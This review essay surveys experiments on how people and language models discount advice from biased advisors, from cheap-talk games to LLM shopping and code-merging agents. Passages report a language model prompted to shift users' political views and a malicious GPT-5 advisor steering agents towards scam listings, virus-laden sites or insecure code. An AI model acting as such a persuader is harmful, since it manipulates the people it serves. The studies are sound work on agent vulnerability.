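When the advisor's bias was 2, a receiver who heard a high number should still have subtracted only 1, because some advisors exaggerated by less than their full bias and an advisor who saw a 5 had no room to exaggerate. After the message "5", receivers chose 3.4 on average. The best choice was 4, and in a babbling equilibrium, where receivers ignore the message, they would have chosen 3. Receivers therefore trusted the message more than that equilibrium predicts, but slightly less than they should have. They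 lost little by this, because after most messages they chose the best or second-best action.

Buyers fared worse in an experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, which Blume, Lai and Lim also describe. A seller who knew the quality of an asset could call it low, medium or high before the buyer made a bid. Many buyers believed the sellers' optimistic claims and often bid more than the asset was worth, although theory predicts that buyers will ignore such claims and that trade will break down. The players swapped roles every round, so these buyers had just been sellers with the same incentive to exaggerate.

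### A receiver who can walk away

In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh studied a game closer to shopping. Eighty business students played in four sessions of twenty, half as advisors and half as clients. The advisor knew which of two projects, A or B, was worth $10 to the client and which was worth nothing, and recommended one. The client also had a safe alternative worth a random amount between $0 and $10. If the client took the alternative, the advisor earned nothing.

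Each session had four series of ten rounds. In the first, the advisor earned $8 whichever project the client chose. In the second, the advisor earned $10 if the client chose A and $5 if the client chose B, and the client knew this. In the third, the advisor was equally likely to have either pay scheme, and the client did not know which. The fourth went back to equal pay, but B was worth at most $5 to the client, which tempted advisors to recommend the project that the client already preferred.

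A client who cares only about average earnings should accept a recommendation when the project's expected value exceeds the alternative. Since the alternative is equally likely to be any amount up to $10, the share of $10 recommendations worth accepting equals the chance that such a recommendation is right. The last column of the table shows this share, calculated from the advisors' actual rate of false claims in the last five rounds of each series.

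| What the client knew | Project recommended | Accepted | Worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor earns the same from both | A | 81% | 89% |
| | B | 76% | 90% |
| Advisor earns more from A | A | 45% | 68% |
| | B | 77% | 82% |
| Advisor may earn more from A | A | 52% | 66% |
| | B | 72% | 66% |
| Equal pay, but B is worth less to the client | A | 58% | 61% |
| | B | 45% | 46% |

When clients knew that A paid the advisor more, they accepted recommendations of A much less often than before and recommendations of B about as often. They were right to discount A, but they discounted it too much. Advisors falsely recommended A in 41 per cent of the cases where B was better. Advisors with no reluctance to lie would have done so every time, which would have made a recommendation of A uninformative, and clients should then have accepted it half the time. Clients actually accepted it 45 per cent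 of the time, about as often as they should have if advisors always lied when it paid. They seem to have reacted to the commission rather than to how advisors with that commission behaved.

The commission does not explain the whole gap, since clients also accepted recommendations too rarely from advisors with equal pay. Chung and Harbaugh suggest that clients disliked risk. Bad experience may also have contributed: after a lie, clients turned down 15 per cent of the recommendations worth taking, against 8 per cent otherwise, though the pattern was noisy. Clients earned $27.42 on average. They would have earned $30.06 by responding best to their advisors and $20 by always taking the alternative, so they got about three-quarters of what the advice could have added.

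### Why people look gullible in one game and wary in another

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. Cai and Wang called receivers too trusting relative to equilibrium, while Chung and Harbaugh called clients too distrustful relative to the best response. The Taiwanese receivers were also a little too distrustful by the best-response benchmark. Forsythe and colleagues' buyers remain an exception, because they lost money by believing what they heard.

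People's responses also depend on what safe option they have. A receiver in the number games has to choose a number, and a cautious one tends to choose near the middle, where the losses are moderate. Chung and Harbaugh's clients could take a sure amount instead, which appeals to anyone who dislikes risk or resents being steered. A shopping agent that may buy nothing is in a similar position. The difficulty of the game also affects behaviour. When Hsieh and Wang cut the number of states from five to three, behaviour moved closer to equilibrium, and the share of advisors who simply added their bias fell from 39 to 25 per cent.

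Advisors also behave differently across designs. Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic information transmission and social preferences*, found more deception than studies of earlier cheap-talk games had. Their senders knew the colour of an object and sometimes wanted it for themselves, and receivers knew that a conflict was possible. Senders often lied even when the receiver's choice could not affect their own payoff. Cabrales and colleagues favour envy as the explanation, since an honest report would have left the receiver richer than the sender. A receiver who trusted these senders as much as it made sense to trust Wang and colleagues' advisors would have trusted them too much.

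Another group of experiments, which followed work by the economist Uri Gneezy in 2005, is a poor guide to how people respond to a known bias, because receivers in those games trust the sender without learning that the sender's interests oppose theirs.

### What disclosure does to the advisor

Disclosing a bias can change the advice as well as how people hear it. According to Chung and Harbaugh's summary, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that receivers discounted disclosed biases too little. Advisors also lied more when the receiver knew of the bias, apparently because disclosure made them feel entitled to exaggerate. Together, these effects can leave receivers worse off after disclosure, even if they are more sceptical. For example, suppose an advisor adds 0.12 to the truth before disclosure and 0.24 after it, while the receiver subtracts nothing before and 0.06 after. The receiver's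 error grows from 0.12 to 0.18.

Chung and Harbaugh found the opposite effect on advisors. Those with the higher commission on A falsely recommended it 56 per cent of the time when clients were unsure of their pay, compared with 41 per cent when clients knew it. Some of the difference may come from practice, because the series in which clients were unsure came later. More surprisingly, when clients could not tell who was biased, advisors paid equally for A and B recommended B in 51 per cent of the cases where A was better, because recommending A looked suspicious and B was easier to sell. Clients did not account for this and accepted B slightly too often, although four sessions are too few to be sure.

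The threat of losing the client may explain the different results. Chung and Harbaugh's advisors earned nothing from a client who walked away, so a client who knew about the commission could punish exaggeration by leaving. An advisor whose listeners hardly react to disclosure doesn't have this reason to avoid exaggerating.

### Warnings about an AI persuader

In a September 2026 preprint, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand studied what happens when people learn of a motive behind an AI's arguments. They had 3,208 Americans discuss political questions with a language model instructed to change their minds. Some participants first read a general warning that such models can make honest mistakes, can be prompted to persuade and may present one side of an issue. In the second of two studies, a third group read the same warning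 plus a sentence stating whether the AI had been told to make them agree or disagree.

Participants who were not warned of the AI's bias moved about 8 points out of 100 towards its side, and warnings cut this shift by 48 per cent across the two studies (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60). Naming the direction of the bias made no measurable difference. In the second study, a general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and a warning that named the direction reduced it by 3.5, and both estimates were uncertain by more than 3 points either way. People can probably work out the direction after a few exchanges with a one-sided debater. Being told the direction would matter more to someone who sees a single recommendation and has no other sign of which way the advisor leans.

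We can't tell whether the halving was a correct discount, because the questions were contested political ones with no right answer to measure against. The warned participants may have resisted good arguments along with bad ones. The general warning also mentions honest mistakes, so it could have worked by making people doubt the AI's competence as well as its motives. Trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly, which suggests that the doubt was mostly limited to the conversation. Orchinik and Rand call for research on making people more discerning instead of more sceptical in general.

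### What to expect of models trained on human text

Human writing contains a great deal about salespeople and their commissions, so it would be surprising if a model trained on it trusted a recommendation equally whether or not the advisor favoured the product. People in Chung and Harbaugh's laboratory did not, after only a few minutes' instruction. The size of the model's discount is much harder to predict, because the players in these games had money at stake and saw the outcome of each round before the next one began, and little human text records that kind of practice.

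People's trust is also calibrated to how human advisors behave. Only seven of Chung and Harbaugh's forty advisors lied at least 80 per cent of the time when lying paid, and eight lied less than 20 per cent of the time or never. Most of the models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues used as advisors added their full bias to their reports, so a receiver that had learned to expect human scruples would correct those reports too little.

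The averages also combine different kinds of people. Some of Cai and Wang's receivers believed what they heard and others expected two rounds of exaggeration, so the average describes few of them. A model might consistently imitate one of these types, switch between them depending on the wording of the prompt, or give the average response. The human experiments give no reason to expect one of these behaviors over the others.

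## Do language models discount when the advisor's incentive is stated?

Language models discount advice when told in the prompt what the advisor stands to gain, and the best models rank speakers in much the same order as people do. Most of the evidence comes from two experiments that Wu and colleagues adapted from studies of people and ran on models released in 2024 and early 2025. The experiments provide much weaker evidence that the discounts are the right size.

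### Advice and spied answers

The first experiment is the counting game from Watson and Morgan's *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* (2024), a study of people. The receiver sees either the advisor's advice or a spied answer. In that study, advice was least honest when the players were competing, and receivers then gave the least weight to both advice and spied answers.

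Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a version of this game, with the same model as both advisor and receiver. Each player gets twenty pictures of blue and yellow circles and must subtract the number of yellow circles from the number of blue ones. The receiver's pictures are harder. The original task was hard for people because they had only two seconds per picture. A time limit doesn't make the task harder for a model, so Wu and colleagues added extra shapes, oversaturated the colours and rotated the receiver's copies. GPT-4o's first guesses were then right about 17 per cent of the time and Claude's about 42 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for people.

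The receiver knows the payoffs. Under cooperative payoffs, both players earn $1 for any question that either answers correctly. Under competitive payoffs, the player with more correct answers earns $1 for each correct answer, and the other earns nothing. The receiver also learns from the prompt that a spied number is always the advisor's real answer, and that advice need not be honest.

Both models moved less towards advice than towards spied answers, as people do. They also moved further under cooperative payoffs than under competitive ones, and the payoffs had a larger effect on the models than on people. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with squares, triangles and stars in thirty colour pairings.

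Step-by-step reasoning made the models move further in every condition. People moved on average 0.34 of the way towards advice and 0.37 of the way towards spied answers. With reasoning, models moved more than 0.60 of the way in three of the four combinations of model and information. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify trust in what others say, but moving further may have been right here. A receiver whose own guess is right one time in six should rely heavily on a player who saw an easier picture, at least when it knows the number is that player's real answer. Watson and Morgan were trying to explain why people underuse such information, so the human shifts are a doubtful standard. For advice, the right shift also depends on how often the advisor lied, so a comparison with people can't settle how far the models should have moved.

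The cooperative payoffs also complicate the measure, because the shift depends on the receiver's goal as well as its beliefs. If the spied answer is right, both players have already earned their dollar, so the receiver can add to the payoff only by giving a different answer. A receiver trying only to earn money would therefore never repeat the spied number, but it might well choose the number next to it, which would look like almost complete trust.

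The experiment shows that these models can act on a reason for doubt when the prompt includes one. The reason here was rather strong, an explicit warning that the advice might be dishonest.

### Sixteen speakers with stated payments

In the second experiment, the listener learns exactly what the speaker earns. In one scenario, someone says they have researched credit cards, recommends the new DoubleCash card and shares a sign-up link. The speaker is a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and earns a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the listener signs up. In the medical scenario, a doctor prescribes a new drug for a serious fungal infection and has received between $0 and $10,000 from its maker. In the property scenario, an estate agent recommends a house and will earn a commission of 1, 5, 10 or 20 per cent. The doctors and agents range from one the listener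 found online to the listener's mother.

The influence score is the model's opinion of the recommended option, from 0 (much worse than the alternatives) to 100 (much better). The model rates all sixteen combinations of speaker and payment in one conversation, in random order, and the prompt presents each one after the first as a hypothetical. The Bayesian predictions come from the model's own trust score for each speaker and incentive score for each payment, also from 0 to 100. A model that gives strangers low trust scores and rates $1,000 as a strong incentive for them should give a low influence score to a card that a stranger is paid $1,000 to recommend.

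Wu and colleagues tested each model in two roles. As decision-maker, the model read that "you" are looking for a card and that somebody has recommended one. As assistant, it read about the recommendation from a user who wanted its opinion. They ran most models forty times in each condition, with and without step-by-step reasoning. To save money, they ran the three reasoning models, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, ten times. These models are trained to reason at length before answering, so they had no separate step-by-step condition.

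The first three columns of figures give the correlation between a model's influence scores and the Bayesian predictions, and the last gives the correlation with people's influence scores.

| Model | Fit to Bayesian model | As decision-maker | As assistant | Fit to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.904 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.876 | 0.880 | 0.873 | 0.922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.855 | 0.836 | 0.941 |
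| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 | 0.796 | 0.780 | 0.925 |
| o3-mini | 0.716 | 0.764 | 0.667 | 0.712 |
| o1 | 0.705 | 0.763 | 0.646 | 0.861 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.608 | 0.613 | 0.603 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.349 | 0.392 | 0.305 | 0.550 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.326 | 0.793 | −0.141 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.288 | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.266 |

The four large models without built-in reasoning did best, and neither the role nor step-by-step reasoning changed their results much. The three small models did worse on both comparisons. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini also agreed with people slightly more closely than the Bayesian predictions did. Wu and colleagues think these models may have picked up some of the shortcuts people use to judge advice, which the Bayesian model leaves out.

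### Reasoning models and the assistant's role

The reasoning models' weaker fit is surprising, because reasoning seems like it should help with this inference. A low correlation can arise because the model misjudges the speakers' motives, or because it judges them sensibly but doesn't use that judgement when it rates the product.

o1 had a good idea of whom to doubt and when, and its trouble seems to be mostly in applying that judgement. When Wu and colleagues put o1's trust and incentive scores into the Bayesian model, the resulting predictions correlated 0.894 with people's ratings. o1's own ratings of the options correlated only 0.705 with the same predictions.

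DeepSeek-R1 has a different problem. Predictions based on its trust and incentive scores correlated 0.823 with people's ratings when it was the decision-maker, but only 0.160 when it was the assistant. As assistant, it misjudged the speakers' motives, so the benchmark built on those judgments was unreliable too. Wu and colleagues describe the −0.141 as complete insensitivity to trustworthiness and incentives. That seems too strong, because DeepSeek-R1's influence scores as assistant still correlated 0.445 with people's, which a completely insensitive model's would not.

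Some of the deficit may come from how the experiment treated reasoning models. It limited their answers to 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and DeepSeek-R1 often writes more than that before it reaches a conclusion. If the limit cut off some answers, it would lower the scores for a reason unrelated to motives. An average over ten runs also has twice the random error of an average over forty.

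The drops for o1 and o3-mini in the assistant's role, about 0.1 each, are too small to rely on. With sixteen combinations in each of three scenarios, a correlation of 0.76 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.86, which includes both of the lower figures. DeepSeek-R1's drop is far too large to be sampling error, but it is one model. Gemma 3-4B, the weakest of the ten, did better as assistant.

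If the role effect is real, it matters most for chatbots, because a user who repeats a salesman's pitch and asks for an opinion puts the chatbot in the assistant's role. A shopping agent that reads the seller's message itself is closer to the decision-maker, but it spends someone else's money, a combination Wu and colleagues did not test.

### What a correlation of 0.9 supports

A high correlation with the Bayesian model does not show that a language model's judgments of the speakers are right, or that its discounts are large enough. The correlation with people's ratings shows that GPT-4o's view of strangers and friends is not unusual, but it doesn't measure the overall level of trust either.

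The result also does not show that the models reason about motives as the Bayesian model does. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2025) collected the human data for *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* by giving the same sixteen combinations to 626 Americans. In each scenario, people's average ratings correlated between 0.94 and 0.99 with the Bayesian model, which had three parameters that they fitted to the data. But subtracting the incentive score from the trust score, a heuristic with no fitted parameters, did about as well, explaining 31.9 per cent of the variation in people's ratings against 31.7 per cent for the Bayesian model. The Bayesian model was better only at predicting how the effect of a payment shrinks when the speaker is someone close.

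The Bayesian model and the subtraction rule are hard to tell apart here because the speaker's gain is unrelated to the listener's. Oktar and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment, with 555 people, in which the two gains rose together. In the credit-card scenario, for example, the company splits the referral bonus equally between the recommender and the person who signs up. The Bayesian model predicts that a larger bonus should now make the recommendation more convincing, while the subtraction rule still predicts the opposite. People rated the options higher as the bonus rose. The Bayesian predictions correlated 0.96 with their average ratings in all three scenarios, while the subtraction rule's correlations were −0.59, −0.21 and −0.49.

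Wu and colleagues used only the design with unconnected gains. A model that had merely learned to trust advice less when commissions are bigger would probably have scored nearly as well as one that works out what the speaker wants. The difference would matter to the woman buying a vacuum cleaner if the shop paid commission only on machines that customers keep for a year. A larger commission would then give the shop's model more reason to recommend the machine that suits her, but an agent that simply discounts advice as commissions rise would become more suspicious as the advice became more trustworthy.

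The format may also have made the task easier than it would be in a shop. The model answers the same question sixteen times with only the speaker and the payment changing, which is a strong clue that these should affect its answer. The comparison with people is fair because they also saw the sixteen combinations together. But a shopping agent usually reads one recommendation from one seller and has to notice for itself that someone else might have been paid less.

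Averaging may also make the models look better than they are. For individual people, the correlation with the Bayesian model was 0.60 on average, far below the correlations for the group as a whole. Averaging forty runs of a model may hide similar variation, and a user sees only one run.

A more obvious worry is that the models had already read the experiment. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* tested the credit-card scenario on 77 people in 2024, and a model with recent enough training data could have seen the wording and results. This probably explains little of the models' success, because the preprint with the medical and property scenarios dates from July 2025, after all ten models had come out. General familiarity with biased advice is harder to rule out. The internet must contain thousands of warnings about friends with referral links and doctors who take money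 from drug companies, so a model could give sensible answers here and still miss an unfamiliar conflict of interest.

### Vigilance towards teachers

*Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, July 2026) appears at first to extend these results to education. It argues that a learner needs to work out a teacher's intentions, and that plain scepticism is the wrong way to do so. Teachers often hold back what they know. A teacher who says only "look at the verb again" probably knows the right translation, and a student who took the hint as a sign of ignorance would learn less from it.

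Chen and colleagues rebuilt both of Wu and colleagues' experiments around translation lessons. In the first, a student translates a difficult sentence and then sees either the teacher's deliberate correction or a translation the teacher revealed by accident. The class has either group goals or individual grades, which represent cooperative and competitive payoffs. In the second, four tutors, including a strict exam coach and a friendly conversation partner, recommend translations to a student who knows each tutor's incentives. A further test uses real teaching material. Chen and colleagues compare ordinary prompts with their own, which tell the model to consider whether the teacher is teaching deliberately, whether the teacher cares more about immediate results or long-term understanding, and what the teacher gains.

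The paper reports that the ordinary models moved less towards corrections than towards accidental translations, and that the new prompts widened the gap. Under group goals with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o moved 0.42 of the way towards a correction and 0.65 towards an accidental translation, compared with 0.38 and 0.71 with the new prompts. In the experiment with tutors, the new prompts produced correlations of 0.937 with the Bayesian model and 0.958 with people's judgements, higher than those of any ordinary model.

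These results deserve little weight. All thirty correlations that Chen and colleagues list for the ten ordinary models in the tutoring experiment match, to the third decimal, the ones Wu and colleagues published for credit cards, drugs and houses. The sixteen figures that Chen and colleagues give for GPT-4o and Claude on real teaching material also match the ones Wu and colleagues had obtained from YouTube advertisements. A new experiment with different characters and questions could not plausibly reproduce these figures. Whatever the explanation, the study can't count as an independent replication, and the improvements it reports have no valid baseline.

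Chen and colleagues also do not name the model they ran with the new prompts, and their figures are hard to reconcile. When they replaced the structured prompt with a simple request to consider the speaker's motives, the correlation with people's judgements fell to 0.783, well below the 0.943 they list for GPT-4o with no such request.

The study also counts a wider gap between corrections and accidental translations as better vigilance, which is an odd measure of success for a study of teaching. A teacher whose class shares a group goal has no evident reason to mislead anyone, so a student who gives a deliberate correction about half the weight of an overheard translation is probably discounting it too much. How models interpret a well-meaning advisor who doesn't say everything is still a good question, but this study doesn't answer it.

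### Newer models

No one seems to have tested 2026 models by directly repeating Wu and colleagues' experiments. Their figures describe models that developers have since replaced. This matters most for the finding about reasoning models, since o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples of the type.

The closest recent evidence concerns competence. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested thirteen models on cases in which two sources disagree and one has been right more often in the past. They asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which account it supported. They then swapped the two records, kept everything else the same and measured how much the model's choices changed. A change of 100 points means the model always sides with the source that has the better record, and 0 means the record makes no difference.

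| Model | Identifies the source with the better record | Change in choices when the records swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

All six models can identify the more reliable source, but they differ greatly in whether this affects their decisions. Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for these choices, but there seems to be little reason to side with the source that has been wrong more often when everything else is equal. GPT-5.4 did respond to other evidence, shifting by 70 points depending on whether the reports were independent of each other.

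A poor track record and a commission are different reasons to doubt an advisor, so GPT-6 Sol's perfect score doesn't mean that it would discount a salesman's advice correctly. However, the gap between judging a source and acting on that judgement resembles o1's in the experiment with sixteen speakers. The gap also appears when the reason for doubt is the advisor's motives. The six frontier models in *Under the Influence* (2026) assessed an advisor's intentions accurately but trusted the advisor anyway.

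Newer models may not have closed this gap. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that thirteen models of various ages and sizes were close to chance at changing their answers more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards the truth, but no better at telling the sources apart.

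## Does the discount hold up in real advertisements, mixed evidence and agent tasks?

Models take a speaker's motives into account much less reliably when they have to infer them than when the prompt states what the speaker earns. An advertisement seldom mentions the size of the fee, a colleague may only hint at his stake in a deal, and a stranger on a message board doesn't have to explain why he is offering advice. The right discount is also harder to work out in these cases, so some of the failures are smaller than they first appear.

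### Sponsored segments on YouTube

Wu and colleagues used real advertising in their third experiment. They drew 300 videos at random from SponsorBlock, a database that marks the sponsored parts of YouTube videos. For each one they collected the title, the channel's name and description, and the transcript of the sponsored part. The products included a VPN service and a nutrition brand. Models may already be biased for or against well-known brands, so they first used GPT-4o to remove brand and product names from the transcripts.

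The language models have to infer the motive here, because they aren't told what the advertiser paid. In separate conversations, each model rated the quality of the product, how good the deal was for the channel, and how much viewers could trust the channel to care about their wellbeing. The Bayesian model of motivated advice then predicted the quality rating from the other two.

These predictions were almost unrelated to the models' ratings. When the prompt stated the payment, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B had all correlated at about 0.85 or more with the Bayesian model. On the advertisements, the twelve correlations (one for each combination of model, role and answering style) ran from −0.011 to 0.190 and averaged 0.06. Nine of them were below about 0.11, the level needed to distinguish a correlation from zero with 300 transcripts. Even at the highest correlation, the Bayesian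 predictions account for less than 4 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

Even a perfectly vigilant receiver would show some of this drop. The earlier experiment varied the speaker and payment but kept the product the same. Here the products differ too, and a sensible listener rates a VPN and a diet supplement differently whoever is praising them, which the Bayesian predictions don't account for. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, suggesting that models may be responding to information about competence that the Bayesian model leaves out. The speakers are also more alike, since all have sponsors. Finally, each rating is a single answer from its own conversation, whereas the earlier figures averaged many runs in which the model rated sixteen speakers side by side.

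The result is still worrying, because a model that rates one channel as sincere and another as greedy should believe the sincere one more, other things being equal, and the ratings show little sign of this. But a low correlation doesn't show that the models believed the advertisements too much, because it doesn't measure how high the ratings were overall.

Wu and colleagues suspect that the extra material in a transcript distracts the models. To test this, they compared the shortest and longest quarters of the transcripts, using a prompt that reminded the models to consider motives. The Bayesian model fitted the short transcripts better in ten of twelve comparisons. The largest gap was for GPT-4o answering directly as the decision-maker, where the fit was 0.386 for short transcripts and −0.001 for long ones.

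In the other two comparisons, both correlations were zero apart from rounding error, and so were two of the figures for long transcripts elsewhere. Real ratings almost never produce a correlation of exactly zero, so the Bayesian model probably predicted the same quality for every transcript in those cases, which would make the comparisons uninformative. The pattern across the rest is fairly consistent, but it could have another cause. Longer advertisements usually describe the product in more detail, and a receiver that pays attention to those details will depart further from predictions based on motive alone.

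### A conflict of interest mentioned in passing

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) put six models in a workplace chat where four sources disagree about a number. In one scenario, an investment firm wants to know what share of a start-up's customers stay with it. A senior partner, a bank, a customer and the firm's analyst each give a figure, and the partner asks the AI assistant for its best estimate. The other scenarios concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease in a county. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and the open-weight models Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think.

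The main measure is the weight a model gives the analyst's advice, using the average of the other three sources as the baseline instead of the model's own first guess. If the others average 46 per cent and the analyst reports 75, a model that answers 60.5, halfway between the two, has given his advice a weight of 0.5.

In half of the threads, the analyst's message ends with a remark that hints at a stake in the outcome. If he reports a high figure, he says he used the model he built when he "sourced" the start-up, meaning he brought the deal to the firm and presumably wants it to go through. If he reports a low figure, he says he found problems with the same model when he turned the start-up down a year ago, so bad news would prove him right. The bank and the customer sometimes have conflicts of interest too. For example, the bank's analyst may have priced the start-up's previous funding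 round, or the customer may have invested in the start-up.

These disclosures had almost no effect. They changed the weight on the analyst by 0.018 on average, and by between −0.006 and 0.027 for individual models. When all the other sources disagreed with the analyst, the change was 0.056, which is 1.6 percentage points of customer retention in the example above. By comparison, describing a sound method with valid statistics, instead of giving only a number, raised the analyst's weight by 0.445, or about 13 points.

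Even the direction of the small effect is hard to interpret. A vigilant receiver should lean more towards the analyst if the bank has the conflict of interest, and less if the analyst has it. Pradhan and Goley give one combined figure for disclosure and do not say whose conflicts it covers. If it covers everyone's, a receiver that handled each conflict correctly could produce opposite effects that partly cancelled out.

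The reasoning traces suggest that the models mostly missed the remarks, rather than noticed a conflict and decided it didn't matter. A human annotator read 100 traces, the text a model writes while working towards its answer, and found a mention of a conflict in only three. However, a trace may not include everything that influenced the answer.

Many of the remarks are also poor tests of vigilance about motives. In the health scenario, the epidemiologist mentions presenting her model at a conference, or says that it predicted the spring surge two weeks early, and both sound like credentials. In the advertising scenario, one remark is about a platform's inflated measurements in the past, which raises doubts about competence. The clearest motive belongs to an advertising agency that wants its fee doubled based on its own results. An average over such different remarks would be close to zero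 even for a fairly careful reader.

The experiment therefore suggests that models don't look for conflicts of interest unless asked, at least when the clue is an insider's aside and the task is to combine numbers. It is only weak evidence that they ignore conflicts of interest.

### Statistics that could not be true

Pradhan and Goley designed the threads mainly to test whether models notice when a source's evidence is impossible. This matters for biased advice because an advisor who wants to persuade can easily invent precise figures. The thread includes no warning that the analyst is dishonest, so the model has to find the problem in the numbers.

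In the retention scenario, the honest analyst reports 75 per cent with a confidence interval (the range that plausibly contains the true value) of 72 to 78, based on 2,400 accounts. The impossible version gives an interval of 74.97 to 75.03, which would require about eight million accounts. In the health scenario, the impossible version gives a correlation of 0.97 between two noisy measures of infection, though their reliability limits it to about 0.75. The flaw in the advertising scenario is much harder to see. The analyst compares two groups of seven regions and reports a p-value of 0.00003, but there are only 3,432 ways to choose the groups, so no p-value from this design can be lower than about 0.0003.

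Impossible statistics should not make a claim more believable. Yet when the analyst was alone against the other sources, impossible statistics added about 74 per cent as much weight to the analyst's claim as valid ones did. Fancy but inappropriate methods added very little, so the models responded to text that looked like competent analysis rather than to jargon in general.

The 74 per cent is an average over three scenarios in which the models behaved quite differently. The table shows the analyst's share of the sources' total influence on the estimate; an equal share would be 25 per cent. The table includes threads with every pattern of agreement, so its figures do not correspond exactly to the 74 per cent.

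| Model | Retention: method only | with valid statistics | with impossible statistics | Health: method only | with valid statistics | with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
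| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |

In the retention scenario, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst almost exactly the same influence with impossible statistics as with none. That is correct by the researchers' standard, though by a stricter one, an analyst who reports impossible statistics might deserve less trust than one who reports none. In the health scenario, all six models gave the analyst more influence when the statistics were impossible than when they were valid.

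Pradhan and Goley also showed the models each claim on its own and asked for a statistical review. Almost every review found the narrow interval. Five of the six models identified the excessive correlation in at least 75 per cent of reviews, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20 per cent. No model found the impossible p-value in more than 23 per cent of reviews, so it seems unfair to blame them for trusting it in a thread. The health scenario is the best evidence that models can fail to use a relevant ability they have.

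The reviews are not quite as impressive as these figures suggest, because all six models also criticised every valid claim. The models were good at finding the specific flaw when there was one, but a reader could not tell whether a claim was flawed from the fact that a model had criticised it.

Some models noticed the flaw in a thread and trusted the analyst anyway. According to an automated judge, models questioned the retention figures in 12 to 29 per cent of their reasoning traces, depending on the model. They questioned the impossible figures in the other scenarios in 6 per cent or less. They still endorsed the analyst in 48 to 77 per cent of the traces where they questioned the retention figures. In one trace, Opus 4.5 called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" and then described the analyst's figure as the most rigorous available.

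A reader could reasonably suspect a typing error in the analyst's interval and still rely mostly on him, because he claims to have 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts and the other three sources give only numbers. But that reader should give him no more weight than if he had left the interval out. Most of the models gave him more in at least two of the three scenarios.

### Familiar names and "sponsored" labels

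Shopping agents also see the name of the site that each offer comes from. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers, using real web search results. They compared offers that met the same requirements and rotated each list so that every offer appeared once in each position.

Every model favoured some sites over others. All twelve preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, and ten preferred Booking.com while half avoided Expedia. When one offer met one requirement fewer than another, agents chose the worse offer about 2 per cent of the time in a typical case if it came from a site they avoided and the better one came from a site they preferred. With the sites reversed, they chose the worse offer 68 per cent of the time. These percentages count only cases in which the agent selected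 exactly one of the two offers.

The site's name caused part of the preference. Hiding the name weakened the preference, and putting a preferred site's name on the same offer made agents choose that offer more often. A name is a reasonable clue if some sites are more reliable than others, particularly when an offer leaves out information. But Booking.com and Expedia have much the same business and presumably much the same motive, so vigilance about motives can't explain why models treat them so differently. These agents do weigh their sources, but they seem to do it by reputation.

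A "sponsored" label would be a more direct clue because it shows that somebody paid for the placement, though usually not how much. None of Song and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, or Pradhan and Goley tested such labels, so we can only guess their effect on agents from related results. Models respond strongly to stated payments, which suggests they would notice the label, but a familiar site name beside it might influence them more.

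It is also unclear how an agent should respond to a "sponsored" label. If a shop lists its best match first, an item's position is useful information, but not when the seller has paid for the top position. The agent should therefore ignore the position of a sponsored item. It has much less reason to think badly of the item itself, and rejecting every sponsored vacuum cleaner would sometimes mean rejecting the one that suits the buyer best.

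### Advice from a stranger with a hidden goal

In the agent experiments in *Under the Influence*, the receiver has no information about the advisor's motive. Six models from 2026 carried out three kinds of task:

- In web navigation, the agent follows links between websites to find a safe download of a video game demo. The pages come from real sites, some of which carry viruses.
- In online commerce, the agent chooses the best of four listings for the same kind of item. The listings come from Facebook Marketplace and Kijiji, and one is a real scam.
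- In code merging, the agent chooses one of four proposed changes to a program. One fixes a security flaw, and the others only appear to fix it or introduce new flaws.

GPT-5 played the advisor and wrote a message of one or two sentences before each decision. A benevolent advisor argued for the best choice, and a malicious advisor argued against it or for a bad choice. The agent's prompt described the recommendation only as "what another player thinks you should do".

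The advisors' messages show why this is difficult. In one set of listings, one of four versions of a 1969 Chevrolet Camaro costs about half as much as the others. The benevolent advisor says the price is suspiciously low, while the malicious one calls the car a bargain and urges the agent to keep the savings. Both are commenting on the same low price, which the agent can see for itself.

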